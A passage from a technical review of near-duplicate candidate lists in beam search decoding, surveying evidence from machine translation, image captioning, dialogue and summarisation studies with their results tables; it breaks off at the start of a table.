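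Many of the modes that beam search misses would add nothing useful. *If beam search is the answer, what was the question?* (2020) points out that the most probable output of such models is often the empty string. Suppose the model in the pronoun example had a 2% chance of ending the text at once. The best "He" text would then have a probability of 0.98 × 0.0180, or 0.0176, which is lower than the empty text's 0.02. An exact list of four would contain the empty text and three "He" texts. A beam of width 4 in which finished texts compete with unfinished ones would drop the empty text one step later, because four extensions have much higher scores.

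*MAP's not dead yet* (2023) reports that the most probable output is empty for a large fraction of inputs, both in a translation model and in a story-writing model. When the search considered only outputs of a given length, the most probable one was almost always good. Excluding empty outputs this way therefore improves the top output, but the outputs ranked below it can still be near-duplicates of it.

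### Equal probability does not mean equal variety

Two lists can differ by less than 0.001 in covered probability and still differ in variety, so a difference this small doesn't show that pruning hardly affects variety. In the exact list of 42 "He" texts, replacing one of the last twenty with the best "It" text lowers the total probability by less than 0.0002, but the new list covers both readings instead of one.

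Ott and colleagues found a much larger mismatch between probability and variety when they compared 200 beam search outputs with 200 random samples for English–French translation. The beam outputs covered 11.1% of the probability and the samples 6.7%. They matched each output to the closest of ten human translations, then counted how many of the ten were matched at least once. The count was 5.0 for the beam outputs and 7.4 for the samples. Some of the samples were poor translations that may have matched a human version almost by chance, so the count probably overstates the samples' advantage. The comparison still shows that a list can cover more probability and have less variety.

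The more probability a list covers, the less an omitted reading can have. If the list covers 60%, any reading it omits has at most 40%, but if it covers 20%, as in translation, the missing reading could have up to 80%. A repetitive list is therefore less worrying in grammar correction, where a handful of texts often covers most of the model's probability.

### Why models favour similar texts

The counting argument explains why a list fills up with variants once the model gives them similar probabilities. In a 2022 talk, *Tackling Intrinsic Uncertainty with SCONES*, Stahlberg describes two reasons why a model might spread probability over many outputs. One is that several outputs are correct, such as "will receive updates until October 2026" and "gets updates till 10/2026". The other is that the model is uncertain which output is correct, for example whether the Pixel phone should be "der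 Pixel" or "das Pixel" in German.

Ordinary models also have to divide a total probability of one among the possible next tokens, so two equally good words can't both have a high probability. Stahlberg describes a model that scores each token separately. At one point in a translation from French, it gave "about" 0.987, "approx" (the start of "approximately") 0.627 and "around" 0.389, which add up to 2.003. With suitable settings, such models made fewer search errors and gave their highest probabilities to adequate translations. This suggests that dividing the total contributes both to search errors and to inadequate translations getting the highest probability. Scoring tokens separately wouldn't necessarily make a list of the most probable outputs more varied, because versions with "about" and "approximately" could both still appear in it.

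Ott and colleagues suspect that translation models spread probability too widely, even for a task with many correct answers, and that this partly explains the repetitive lists. Two human French translations of the same English sentence overlapped more (average BLEU 44.5) than two random samples from the model (28.6).

Ott and colleagues conjecture that a neural network cannot easily give a high probability to one text and none to very similar texts. Their evidence comes from models trained on data in which exact copies of the source sentence replaced some translations. The models also produced partial copies, which the data did not contain. When copies were rare in the training data, the models' samples contained too few exact copies, but exact and partial copies together appeared at about the same rate as copies in the data. Some of the probability of each exact copy had gone to similar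 texts. If the same happens with good translations, an exact search will find close variants of them near the top of its list. The copying experiment did not measure how varied such lists are.

### What a wider beam adds

Widening the beam reduces search errors and makes room for more texts. By Huang's count, a beam of width 16 can hold every combination of four two-way choices, and widening it to 128 adds only three more choices. *Massive-scale Decoding for Text Generation using Lattices* reports small gains from wider beams, which is consistent with this count.

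In the same experiments, each additional text added few new two-word sequences. A single news summary from greedy decoding contained 23 different sequences on average, and 20 summaries from beam search contained 61 together. The 19 extra summaries therefore added 38 sequences, or two each. Replacing one word in the middle of a sentence also creates two, one with the word before it and one with the word after. In Chinese–English translation, the greedy output had 40 sequences and twelve outputs had 63 together, again about two for each extra text.

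In tests by Ott and colleagues, increasing the beam width from 5 to 200 raised the number of human translations matched from 1.9 to 5.0 out of ten. This gain in variety took forty times as many candidates, and the top-ranked translation got worse, falling from 41.4 to 36.2 BLEU against the standard reference.

The openings that a wider beam keeps are not always useful. Cohen and Beck (2019), in *Empirical Analysis of Beam Search Performance Degradation in Neural Sequence Models*, studied translation, image captioning and summarisation (as listed in *Leveraging Sentence Similarity in Natural Language Generation*, 2019). As the beam widened, more of the selected texts had a very improbable token near the start, followed by highly probable tokens. These texts tended to score worse in evaluation than texts with lower overall probability that lacked this pattern.

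The earlier "It" text with a probability of 0.12 has the same form, and so do the copied source sentences that Ott and colleagues found.

Cohen and Beck tested their explanation by forbidding large discrepancies, meaning steps at which the search picks a token much less probable than the most probable one. Quality then no longer fell as the beam widened. The rule removes copied sentences, but it also limits variety because it filters tokens by probability, regardless of meaning. For example, it would remove a correct translation that begins with an improbable pronoun.

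More search can also make results worse in current language models, although the evidence concerns quality rather than repetition. In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) ran beam search over whole steps of reasoning, each about a paragraph long, on questions in subjects such as mathematics and medicine. When they ranked the steps by the model's own confidence in the text, widening the search from one path to four left one model's accuracy unchanged and lowered that of two others by 5.4 and 3.9 percentage points. When a separate model trained to judge reasoning steps ranked them instead, the same widening raised accuracy by 3.4 to 8.9 points.

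Dalal and colleagues attribute the difference to noise in the scores. If one correct step competes with n − 1 wrong ones, the largest boost that noise gives any wrong step is about σ√(2 ln(n − 1)), where σ is the typical error in a score. At width 4 their search compares 16 steps, so the correct one has to be about 2.3σ better than the others to stay ahead. A wider beam helps only if the score is accurate enough. If the score is a text's probability, a wider beam finds more probable texts, which may be neither better nor more varied.

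### How much of the repetition comes from pruning

The two pronoun examples show that pruning can account for anything from none to all of the repetition. When a probability of 0.35 is spread over 64 "It" texts, an exact list of four omits them just as beam search does. When a single "It" text has a probability of 0.12, only pruning keeps it off the list. Pruning matters most when a reading has an improbable opening but few possible continuations. If the reading has many wordings, each may be too improbable to make even an exact list. Translation usually allows many wordings, so ranking by probability is likely to account for much of the repetition there. For the grammar correction model, beam search found the mode every time at widths above 10, so pruning can account for little at the top of the list.

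The lattice paper also tested a search that explored the most promising unfinished texts in any order and completed each one greedily, instead of pruning at every step. With about the same amount of computation as beam search, it produced summaries containing 167 different two-word sequences instead of 61. Its best summary was closer to the human one than beam search's best, but its average summary was slightly further away. Much of what beam search discards is therefore usable, and in these experiments it discarded 71% of the prefixes it had explored for summaries. But the alternative search didn't return the most probable texts either, so this result doesn't show that an exact list of them would be varied. The extra variety came both from avoiding pruning and from accepting less probable texts, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

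A direct test would count the readings in an exact list and a beam search list for the same sentences. Stahlberg and colleagues had both kinds of list but compared them only by probability, so their results don't show what percentage of the repetition comes from each cause. The results do make it unlikely that better search alone would solve the problem in translation. For lists of 100 translations, exact search could raise the total probability the list covers by less than 0.001 in most of their tests, and some of that gain could come from translations that are too short or empty.

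## Evidence from machine translation

Translation researchers were measuring near-duplicate lists before neural networks became standard, so the evidence covers several generations of systems. The older scores are low by current standards, and some findings may hold only for systems that often translate badly.

### Twenty varied translations against the twenty best

Gimpel, Batra and colleagues (2013), in *A Systematic Exploration of Diversity in Machine Translation*, translated Arabic, Chinese and German into English with statistical systems. Such systems divide the source sentence into short phrases, look up translations for each phrase and search for the combination with the best score. To get a varied list, they ran the whole search up to twenty times per sentence, each time with a penalty for repeating earlier results:

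new score(y) = score(y) − λ × (number of n-word sequences that y shares with the translations already chosen)

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose n is 6 and the list already contains "We will meet in front of the bank." A candidate that only changes the full stop to an exclamation mark keeps three of the four six-word sequences, so it loses 3λ. A candidate that only changes "will" to "shall", or "bank" to "bench", loses 2λ. "Our meeting point is outside the bank." loses nothing. Like distinct-n, the penalty depends on wording, not on meaning.

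They tried values of n from 2 to 9 and kept the one with the best oracle score on a small, separate set of sentences. That value was 6 for Arabic and Chinese and 7 for German, so the best lists avoided repeating long stretches of text but could reuse short phrases.

The oracle scores below are in BLEU, on a scale from 0 to 100. The Arabic and Chinese tests had four human translations per sentence and the German test had only one, so scores aren't comparable across columns.

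| List | Arabic | Chinese | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top translation only | 50.1 | 36.9 | 21.8 |
| 20 best | 54.0 | 40.3 | 24.7 |
| 20 best, without identical strings | 56.6 | 44.1 | 26.7 |
| 20 varied | 58.5 | 46.4 | 28.6 |
| 200 best, without identical strings | 59.6 | 46.4 | 29.5 |
| 1,000 best | 59.8 | 46.4 | 29.8 |

Twenty varied translations do almost as well as a list of 1,000, and equally well for Chinese. But much of their lead over the ordinary 20-best list comes from avoiding exact duplicates rather than near-duplicates. A statistical system can often build the same English sentence in several ways, for example by translating "vor der Bank" as one phrase or as two. Each way is a separate derivation with its own place on the list, so an ordinary list can contain the same string many times.

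Removing these repeats raises the oracle score by 2.6 points for Arabic, 3.8 for Chinese and 2.0 for German, which is more than half of the lead in each language. The remaining lead over a list of distinct strings is 1.9, 2.3 and 1.9 points. This remaining lead is more relevant to neural beam search, because neural beam search can't keep the same token sequence twice.

The long lists also had less variety than their length suggests. Gimpel and colleagues extracted the lists of distinct strings from the 1,000-best lists, and for some sentences the 1,000 derivations may have produced fewer than 200 different translations.

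### Did the extra variety improve the final translation?

Gimpel and colleagues also tried three practical uses for the lists, including system combination, in which a program assembles a new translation from parts of several others. Ordinary lists of 10, 15 or 20 candidates gave almost no improvement over the top translation. Varied lists gained up to 1.3 BLEU points for Arabic and 0.7 for Chinese, but at most 0.2 for German.

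They then divided the test sentences into quarters by the quality of the top translation. Each cell below gives three BLEU scores, for the top translation, a combination of the 15 best distinct translations, and a combination of 15 varied ones, in that order.

| Sentences | Arabic | Chinese | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst quarter | 30.1 / 30.4 / 31.3 | 15.2 / 16.7 / 17.7 | 5.3 / 5.9 / 7.6 |
| Second quarter | 44.1 / 44.7 / 45.3 | 28.9 / 29.0 / 30.6 | 14.4 / 14.9 / 15.2 |
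| Third quarter | 55.1 / 55.2 / 57.8 | 41.0 / 41.2 / 41.7 | 23.7 / 23.8 / 23.4 |
| Best quarter | 70.0 / 68.4 / 69.1 | 57.5 / 56.6 / 56.9 | 40.9 / 40.6 / 39.6 |

Compared with the top translation, varied lists improve the worst quarter of sentences by 1.2 to 2.5 points and make the best quarter slightly worse. Some of this pattern would appear with any change to the system, because the worst quarter includes sentences on which the top translation happened to score badly. A different translation will tend to do better on those sentences, and worse on sentences in the best quarter where the top translation happened to score well.

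The list of 15 distinct strings is a fairer comparison because it has the same bias. Varied lists still gain 0.9 to 1.7 points over it in the worst quarter. For German, the gain shrinks steadily and becomes a loss on easier sentences. For Arabic, the largest gain, 2.6 points, is in the third quarter. The claim that variety mainly helps difficult sentences therefore holds better for German and Chinese than for Arabic.

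Reranking gave smaller gains. The reranker used 36 additional measurements of each candidate, such as how probable its words and grammar were in large collections of English. For Arabic, it scored 51.2 with an ordinary list of 1,000 and 51.8 with 20 varied translations plus 50 close variants of each, although the oracle scores of these lists differed by 3.4 points. For Chinese and German, its scores with the two kinds of list were within 0.1 of each other.

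With only 20 Arabic candidates, removing exact repeats helped the reranker as much as adding variety. It scored 50.6 on the ordinary list, 51.2 on the same list without repeats and 51.1 on the varied list. Most of the benefit of the long varied list came from training. A reranker trained on varied lists scored 51.7 on ordinary ones, while one trained on ordinary lists scored only 50.5 on varied ones, perhaps because its training lists had not included such different candidates.

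In the third use, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, saw three machine translations of an Arabic or Chinese sentence without the original. They then wrote one fluent English sentence that captured the meaning. The three translations came from a list of the five best distinct translations half the time, and from a varied list of five the rest of the time. Other workers compared the results with a human translation, making 10,800 judgments.

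Overall, the judges slightly preferred the sentences people wrote from the ordinary lists. They preferred those from the varied lists only when the system's top translation was poor, with a BLEU score below about 35. Gimpel and colleagues suggest that when the top translation is already good, different versions distract the reader from it. This result is the most likely to depend on a weak system, since a better system would produce fewer sentences for which the alternatives helped. The test also rewarded only the meaning in the human translation, so it couldn't show whether varied lists would help someone who wants to know that a sentence has two meanings.

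### The same problem in neural translation

Neural systems no longer filled their candidate lists with identical strings, but they still produced near-duplicates. In *Mutual Information and Diverse Decoding Improve Neural Machine Translation*, Li and Jurafsky found that most candidates differed only in punctuation or minor changes in word form. For English–German, distinct-1 within a sentence's list was 0.54% and distinct-2 was 1.55%.

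These numbers are tiny partly because the lists were so long, with about 2,500 candidates per sentence. If a candidate averaged 25 words, a list would contain 62,500 words but only about 340 distinct ones, or one for every seven candidates. When the search penalised lower-ranked continuations of the same prefix, distinct-1 rose to 0.95% and distinct-2 to 2.84%. On the same assumption, a list would have about 590 distinct words, or one for every four candidates, which is still highly repetitive. Li and Jurafsky set the penalty's strength to get the best translations, so a stronger penalty might have produced more variety but worse translations.

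They then reranked the lists with the method Li and colleagues had used for dialogue, also scoring each translation by its probability as ordinary text. The scores below are in BLEU. "Basic" models have no attention and compress the source sentence into a fixed number of values.

| Model | Top output, no reranking | Reranked ordinary list | Reranked list with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, basic | 13.2 | 15.4 | 15.8 |
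| English–German, attention | 20.5 | 22.1 | 22.6 |
| English–French, basic | 29.0 | 31.7 | 32.2 |
| English–French, attention | 33.4 | 35.7 | 36.3 |

The attention models also replaced unknown words with dictionary translations, so attention is not the only difference between the rows. The penalty added 0.4 to 0.6 points on top of the 1.6 to 2.7 gained by reranking an ordinary list. In two of these rows, the gain the paper reports for the penalty is smaller than the difference between its scores. By either figure, nearly doubling the number of different words in the list improved the chosen translation only a little.

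These were early neural models. Two years later, Ott and colleagues used models that scored 24.8 for English–German and 41.0 for English–French on 500 sentences from the same test sets. Professional translators preferred the French model's output to the human translation in 46.4% of comparisons, and the human translation in 42.0%, so the lack of variety that Ott and colleagues found in French doesn't come from a weak model. For German, the translators preferred the human translation 80% of the time.

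In their comparison with ten human translations, described earlier, each method produced 200 candidates for each French sentence. Measured against the closest human version, beam search outputs averaged 56.4 BLEU and random samples averaged 39.1. A list of beam search outputs is thus more reliable than a list of samples, though less varied.

Human translators can also vary widely on simple text. The French training data, which includes European Parliament records, contains a sentence about the president cutting off the speaker almost 800 times, with 36 different translations. The model's probabilities for these translations were fairly close to how often translators had used them. This is only one sentence, and a frequent one, but it suggests that a model can learn the full range of translations and that the search then returns only part of it.

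A valid translation can also get a low BLEU score. For an English question about an election, some of the model's French samples used "choix" instead of "élection". The two nouns have different genders, so other words changed form as well, and a correct translation scored low because it shared few word sequences with the reference. This problem especially affects oracle scores computed with only one reference, such as those for German in the 2013 experiments.

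In *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation*, Roberts, Liang and colleagues (2020) question Ott and colleagues' conclusion that models spread their probability too widely. Many translation models use label smoothing, a training method that assigns a small probability to every token, even wrong ones. Roberts and colleagues call the wide spread an obvious consequence of this method and note that Ott and colleagues don't document whether their models used it. In their own tests, label smoothing made random samples considerably worse but hardly changed beam search outputs. Comparing sampling with beam search on a model trained this way can therefore make sampling look worse than it would without label smoothing.

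### How search favours the more common word

Ott and colleagues tested whether search exaggerates differences in word frequency. They chose ten words in the training data and replaced each occurrence with one of two invented versions, controlling how often each version appeared. A model trained on this data should use each version about as often as the data does, and random samples from the model did so at every rate tested. Beam search used a version too rarely when its share was half or less, and too often when its share was higher. Because beam search looks for the most probable text, it tends to choose the more common version each time instead of reproducing a 60/40 split.

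Pronoun gender can be an example of this. Roberts and colleagues compared beam search with sampling in German–English translation. Where the human translation had "she", sampling produced it 35% of the time and beam search 4%. For "her", the figures were 33% and 2%. Beam search also replaced female pronouns with male ones more often than sampling did, and it never replaced male pronouns with female ones.

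The size of this difference is hard to trust, because the two methods used different models. Beam search normally scores much higher, so to get the same BLEU score of 16.2 from both, the study paired beam search with a model trained for only a third of one pass through the data. Libovický (2020), in his blog *Machine Translation Weekly*, called the undertraining "a rather suspicious move". A model so early in training may not have learned when to use the rarer pronouns.

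Roberts and colleagues' results from fully trained models are more convincing. In translation into English, where the training data has more male pronouns, beam search increased their share. In translation into German, it increased the share of "sie", which is the more common pronoun there because it can mean "she", "they" or "you". Beam search therefore favours whichever pronoun is more frequent. It also changed the text in ways unrelated to gender. A simple classifier based on word frequencies could distinguish beam search outputs from human translations with over 60% accuracy, but it couldn't do the same for samples drawn at temperature 1.

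These experiments used only one output per sentence, so they don't show whether the less common pronoun appears further down the list. In *First the Worst*, Saunders, Sallis and Byrne (2021) examined the lower-ranked candidates too. They translated English sentences in which a pronoun shows the gender of a person with a particular job. For example, "The engineer left early because she was ill" needs "die Ingenieurin" in German, not "der Ingenieur". They chose the candidate from each list that best matched the known answer, then measured how often these candidates had the right gender. They also made lists by allowing the search to change only the grammatical gender of words in the top translation.

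| Percentage with the right gender | German | Spanish | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top output, beam width 4 | 60.1 | 47.8 | 47.5 |
| Best of 4 | 66.5 | 53.9 | 52.0 |
| Best of 20 | 74.3 | 63.5 | 59.3 |
| Best of 4 gender variants | 77.9 | 55.7 | 54.5 |
| Best of 20 gender variants | 84.2 | 66.3 | 65.3 |

About a quarter of the German sentences and about 40% of the Hebrew ones had no translation with the right gender among their 20 candidates. Some of these failures may be errors by the programs that identified the gender of each translated word. Four variants that differed only in gender were more useful than 20 ordinary candidates in German but less useful in Spanish and Hebrew, so restricting the differences to gender does not always make up for a shorter list.

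The correct candidates were also easy to find. When another program worked out the gender from the English pronoun, accuracy with 20 ordinary German candidates fell only from 74.3% to 72.9%. Reranking did much better here than in the 2013 experiments because the English sentence shows which candidate is right. Reranking loses this advantage when the English doesn't reveal the gender.

### Translation with recent models

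The lack of variety persists in larger models built for translation. *Multi-Hypothesis Distillation of Multilingual Neural Translation Models for Low-Resource Languages* (Galiano-Jiménez, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of generating ten translations per sentence with NLLB-200, a translation model for 200 languages. The language pairs tested were drawn from English, Swahili, Igbo and Bambara. Beam search gave similar translations as measured by Self-BLEU, even in a version designed to make them differ, while sampling gave more varied ones.

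Individual samples were worse than beam search translations. From English to Swahili, a single beam search translation scored 59.2 on chrF++, which measures overlap in characters and words with a reference translation, against 51.3 for top-p sampling and 49.1 for top-k. But when small models were trained on 100,000 source sentences with ten translations of each, they generally learned more from samples than from beam search outputs. The benefit disappeared when only the best of the ten samples was kept, so it came from the variety of the samples rather than from one especially good translation. With a million source sentences, samples no longer had a consistent advantage, perhaps because the larger collection already contained enough different words.

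Beam search can also fail to find enough good candidates to fill a long list. Galiano-Jiménez and colleagues compared the probability of each beam search output with the median probability of 256 samples for the same sentence. The outputs below the median came mostly from short sentences and from language pairs that the model translated badly. For such inputs, a list of ten may contain a few good near-duplicates and some poor translations, and a higher distinct-n wouldn't indicate this.

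Beam search is still used for translation with large language models. *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) describes it as common practice in the field. In *Beyond Decoder-only* (2025), TowerInstruct-7B, a language model adapted for translation, had an average quality score of 83.2 over seven language pairs using beam search with width 5, compared with 81.2 using sampling. Most of that gap came from English–Czech, where sampling did very badly. *GRRM* (2026) used beam search with width 4 as a strong baseline for models that translate directly, but left it out for models that write a long chain of reasoning first because it would be too slow.

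*Quality-Aware Decoding* (Koneru, Huck and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which every candidate translation has the same early error. The English paragraph begins with "Department of Homeland Security", which should become "Ministerium für Innere Sicherheit". The model divided its probability between two tokens that could correctly begin the third word, "Inn" and "Inner", and the wrong lower-case "inn" had a higher probability than either. None of the top 25 candidates contained the correct translation, so no reranker could have recovered it.

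One experiment compared two uses of a second model trained to judge unfinished translations. When the model reranked 25 finished English–German candidates, paragraphs scored an average of 87.40 on XCOMET-XXL, an automatic measure of translation quality. When it guided each step of a search of width 5, they scored 88.95. The gap was smaller for single sentences, which scored 87.41 with reranking and 88.06 with guidance. This fits the earlier argument that a list of fixed length covers a smaller share of the possible choices as the text grows. The evidence is indirect, because guidance can also prevent errors that variety wouldn't fix, and the experiment didn't measure how similar the 25 candidates were.

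In *Ladders in Chaos*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) measured repetition in translations sampled from language models. They translated English into six languages in two ways: by drawing up to 30 independent samples, or by asking the model up to 30 times in one conversation to "translate again for a better version". A separate quality model then chose the best result. The scores below are for Qwen3-32B. COMET and MetricX are automatic measures that compare a translation with a human one. Higher is better on COMET, and lower is better on MetricX.

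| Method | COMET | MetricX |
|---|---|---|
| First translation | 81.33 | 3.98 |
| Best of 30 independent samples | 83.47 | 3.01 |
| Best of 30 successive attempts | 83.28 | 2.69 |
| Best of 30 successive attempts, with only the first and latest kept in view | 83.72 | 2.56 |

When the model made successive attempts at a translation, the second almost never repeated the first exactly, while independent samples repeated each other more often at that stage. In later rounds, the successive attempts became the more repetitive of the two, as the model increasingly returned to translations it had already given. Hiding most of its earlier attempts reduced this repetition. Human judges found the best successive attempts more fluent but less accurate than the best independent samples, so some of the added variety may have come from departures from the source text.

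The experiment didn't include beam search, so it can't show which method produces more repeats. Wu and colleagues also counted only exact matches, so the share of near-duplicates could be much higher than the share of exact repeats.

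## Evidence from captions, dialogue, summaries, recommendations and video

A translation has to keep the meaning of its source sentence, but two captions of the same photo can mention completely different things. Beam search can therefore leave out more when it generates captions, dialogue or summaries than when it translates. Much of the evidence compares ordinary beam search with Vijayakumar and colleagues' diverse beam search, which splits the beam into groups and penalises each group for choosing the same tokens as earlier groups.

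### Captions for simple and complex photos

Vijayakumar and colleagues generated 20 captions per photo with each method. They trained the caption model on the COCO photo collection and tested it on COCO and a second collection, PASCAL-50S. They measured quality with SPICE, which compares the objects, properties and relationships in a caption with those in captions written by people.

| Measurement | Ordinary beam search | Diverse beam search |
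|---|---|---|
| COCO, distinct-4 | 5.67 | 13.44 |
| COCO, SPICE of the top caption | 16.27 | 16.78 |
| COCO, SPICE of the best of 20 | 27.34 | 28.09 |
| PASCAL-50S, distinct-4 | 2.50 | 7.33 |
| PASCAL-50S, SPICE of the top caption | 4.93 | 5.36 |
| PASCAL-50S, SPICE of the best of 20 | 8.74 | 9.29 |

These distinct-4 values exceed 1, so the number of different four-word sequences must have been divided by something other than the number of words, and only the ratios between methods are informative. By those ratios, variety more than doubled on COCO and almost tripled on PASCAL-50S. The paper's text reports an increase of "almost 300%", which is more than either pair of numbers supports.

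On PASCAL-50S, diverse beam search also found more probable captions. The log-probability of its most probable caption averaged −6.53, against −6.91 for ordinary beam search, a difference that corresponds to a caption about 1.5 times as probable. Ordinary beam search must therefore have missed the most probable caption for at least some of these photos.

The oracle score was highest when every group held a single hypothesis. Moderate penalties (0.2 to 0.8) worked well on most tasks, while very strong ones produced ungrammatical text. A penalty for words with similar meanings did no better than the simplest penalty, which counts only identical tokens at the same position.

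Vijayakumar and colleagues then asked whether variety helps more when a photo contains more. They measured a photo's complexity by how long people take to find an object in it. For COCO they had to estimate this time with a program, and its estimates had a correlation of only 0.41 with measured times. For PASCAL-50S they also showed workers the captions from both methods, and counted a method as better for a photo if at least three of five workers preferred its captions.

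| Photos | Gain in best-of-20 SPICE on COCO | Photos on which workers preferred the diverse captions, PASCAL-50S |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.67 | 50.5% of 481 |
| Average | 0.91 | 69.9% of 409 |
| Complex | 1.13 | 83.6% of 110 |

Workers preferred the diverse captions on 84% of complex photos but only half of simple ones, which helps to explain why those captions did better. This difference would be expected if near-duplicate captions do most harm where there are several things to say. If searching more effectively were the only reason for the new method's better captions, there would be no obvious reason for the difference.

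The workers' preferences are stronger evidence than the SPICE gains. The gains for the three classes average 0.91 when weighted by the number of photos, but the gain on all of COCO was 0.75. The two figures should match, so differences of a few tenths of a point between the classes may not be reliable.

Another explanation for the rise is that a crowded photo gives the model more to get wrong, and a list of different guesses is more likely to include a correct one. For a photo of people with laptops, the diverse list includes both "Two people sitting at a table with laptops" and "Three people are sitting at a table with laptops", and at most one of these gives the right number. The results therefore support the claim that variety helps when the model is uncertain, but they don't show how often the extra captions were all correct.

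One of the simple photos shows how a repetitive list can hide an error. All six ordinary captions that the paper prints for it mention a black bear standing in grass or a field, while three of the six diverse captions mention a dog instead. Vijayakumar and colleagues present the photo as a case where the diverse captions are better because the test photos differ from the training photos, so the animal is presumably a dog, which someone who saw only the ordinary captions would have had no reason to suspect.

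The diverse lists also have faults. Two of the three dog captions are identical, because different groups can produce the same text. One diverse caption for a photo of a man on a motorcycle describes him as flying a kite, and workers preferred the ordinary captions for that photo.

### Questions about photos, and a weak translation model

Vijayakumar and colleagues repeated the test with a model that writes questions about a photo. Distinct-4 rose from 5.23 to 12.24, about the same ratio as for COCO captions, and the SPICE score of the best of 20 questions rose from 26.74 to 27.94. They attribute this gain of 1.20, compared with 0.75 for captions, to the greater variety of questions people can ask about a photo.

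The gains, calculated from the paper's scores, again rose with complexity, from 0.11 for simple photos to 0.55 for average ones and 1.14 for complex ones. But the scores also give a gain over all photos that is larger than the gain in any class, which is impossible, so at least one score must be wrong. The direction of the effect agrees with the caption results, but its size is uncertain.

In English–French translation, diverse beam search raised distinct-4 from 3.23 to 5.54 and the best of 20 translations from 18.44 to 18.77 BLEU. The model, which Vijayakumar and colleagues trained on European Parliament records and tested on news, was weak. Its top translation scored only 13.5 BLEU with ordinary beam search, whereas the English–French model of Ott and colleagues scored 41.0 on a different test set. The 0.33-point gain is therefore weak evidence of what diverse beam search would add to a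 good model.

### Dialogue

In *Comparison of Diverse Decoding Methods from Conditional Language Models*, Ippolito, Kriz and colleagues (2019) tested many decoding methods on the same dialogue model, which they had trained on film subtitles. Each method produced ten replies to each of 100 lines from films. Three workers judged whether each reply was fluent, adequate and interesting, giving 3,000 sets of judgments per method.

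| Method | Fluent | Adequate | Interesting | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search, width 10 | 95.0% | 62.1% | 33.6% | 0.45 |
| Same, penalising repeated tokens | 92.3% | 59.9% | 36.6% | 0.37 |
| Same, choosing from groups of similar prefixes | 93.6% | 58.2% | 38.1% | 0.46 |
| Five searches that avoid each other's prefixes | 90.3% | 52.0% | 33.5% | 0.74 |
| Beam search, width 100, ten most probable replies | 96.4% | 61.1% | 33.2% | 0.61 |
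| Beam search, width 100, ten replies from different clusters | 94.4% | 59.9% | 34.6% | 0.70 |
| Sampling from the ten most probable tokens | 74.5% | 41.8% | 38.7% | 0.80 |
| Sampling from all tokens | 55.0% | 30.3% | 38.6% | 0.87 |

Distinct-2 is a poor guide to which replies people find interesting. Running five searches raised it from 0.45 to 0.74, but workers found the replies no more interesting. Choosing from groups of similar prefixes made the replies more interesting but barely changed distinct-2. The human replies in the film scripts were rated far more interesting than those from any method, at 63.6%, although workers rated them less fluent than beam search (79.5%).

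One printed example suggests why varied wording added so little. Ten replies from different clusters to the line "Look, nobody knows we did it." included "I don't think so.", "What do you mean?" and "Why didn't you tell me?" These replies share few words, but each could follow almost any line in a film.

The penalty for repeated tokens was meant to make the replies more varied, but it made them less varied. It was based on diverse beam search, but Ippolito and colleagues describe it as comparing each extension with the prefixes kept at the previous step, not with those of other groups. They used the penalty strength from the original experiments and warn that settings chosen this way might explain some of the differences between methods.

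The two beam search rows in which replies are ranked by probability suggest that pruning causes some of the repetition. With a width of 10, the list had a distinct-2 of 0.45. With a width of 100, the ten most probable replies had a distinct-2 of 0.61, and their words were no less predictable to the model on average. If the narrow beam had pruned only replies too improbable for the top ten, the two lists would have been the same. It therefore seems to have lost varied replies that were probable enough to belong on the list. However, Ippolito and colleagues don't report the length of the replies, and shorter ones would also raise distinct-2.

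The same change had a smaller effect on COCO captions, where distinct-2 rose from 0.26 to 0.31. This test used a stronger model than the 2016 experiments did, with a SPICE score of 19.3 for the top caption, and each method produced ten captions.

| Method | Distinct-2 | Average SPICE | SPICE of the best of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search, width 10 | 0.26 | 19.4 | 28.3 |
| Same, penalising repeated tokens | 0.27 | 19.4 | 28.2 |
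| Beam search, width 100, ten captions from different clusters | 0.38 | 18.6 | 28.8 |
| Sampling, temperature 0.7 | 0.52 | 17.0 | 27.8 |
| Sampling, temperature 1 | 0.71 | 13.3 | 24.7 |

Sampling at temperature 0.7 doubled distinct-2 but slightly lowered the quality of the best caption. Across all the methods that Ippolito and colleagues tried on captions, average SPICE and distinct-2 were correlated at −0.84. Generating a hundred captions and choosing ten dissimilar ones gave the best result, but it scored only half a point higher than a beam of width 10 and took much more computation.

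### Summaries and questions about a passage

Summaries leave more room for choice than captions, because a writer has to decide which facts to include. *Massive-scale Decoding for Text Generation using Lattices* compared methods that produced about 20 summaries for each of 100 news articles. The table includes nucleus sampling with p = 0.8 and p = 0.9. A lower Self-BLEU means more variety, and ROUGE-2 measures how many two-word sequences a summary shares with one written by a person.

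| Measurement | Beam search | Diverse beam search | Sampling, p = 0.8 | Sampling, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-BLEU | 87 | 79 | 57 | 50 |
| Different two-word sequences | 61 | 91 | 237 | 273 |
| ROUGE-2 of the best summary | 26.3 | 25.5 | 30.2 | 28.1 |
| Average ROUGE-2 | 17.7 | 15.9 | 14.5 | 13.3 |

Diverse beam search made the summaries only slightly less alike and lowered both quality scores. One reason may be its penalty strength of 1.5, since Vijayakumar and colleagues found in their 2016 experiments that 0.2 to 0.8 worked well for most tasks.

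Sampling with p = 0.8 raised the quality of the best summary by 3.9 points but lowered the average by 3.2. Raising p to 0.9 made the list even more varied, but its best summary got worse. A better best summary makes up for a lower average only if there is a way to find it, and the model's own probabilities were almost useless for this. Within the beam search lists, the difference in log-probability between the top summary and another one had a correlation of only 0.09 with the difference in ROUGE-2.

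In translation, the same sampling method did not find better candidates than beam search. With about 12 outputs per sentence, the best translation from beam search scored 32.2 BLEU for Chinese–English and 52.6 for French–English, against 31.5 and 51.0 for sampling with p = 0.8. A varied list may be more useful when a wider range of outputs is acceptable, which could explain the difference from summarization, but the summary and translation experiments also used different models and quality measures.

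Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern when a model had to write a question whose answer appeared in a given passage. The table covers two sets of passages, QuoRef and DROP, and the XSum news summaries. Each cell gives a distinct-n score followed by an oracle score based on ROUGE, both as percentages. The DROP and XSum scores average several versions of each measure, so scores are comparable only within a row.

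| Task | Beam search | Diverse beam search | Sampling, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
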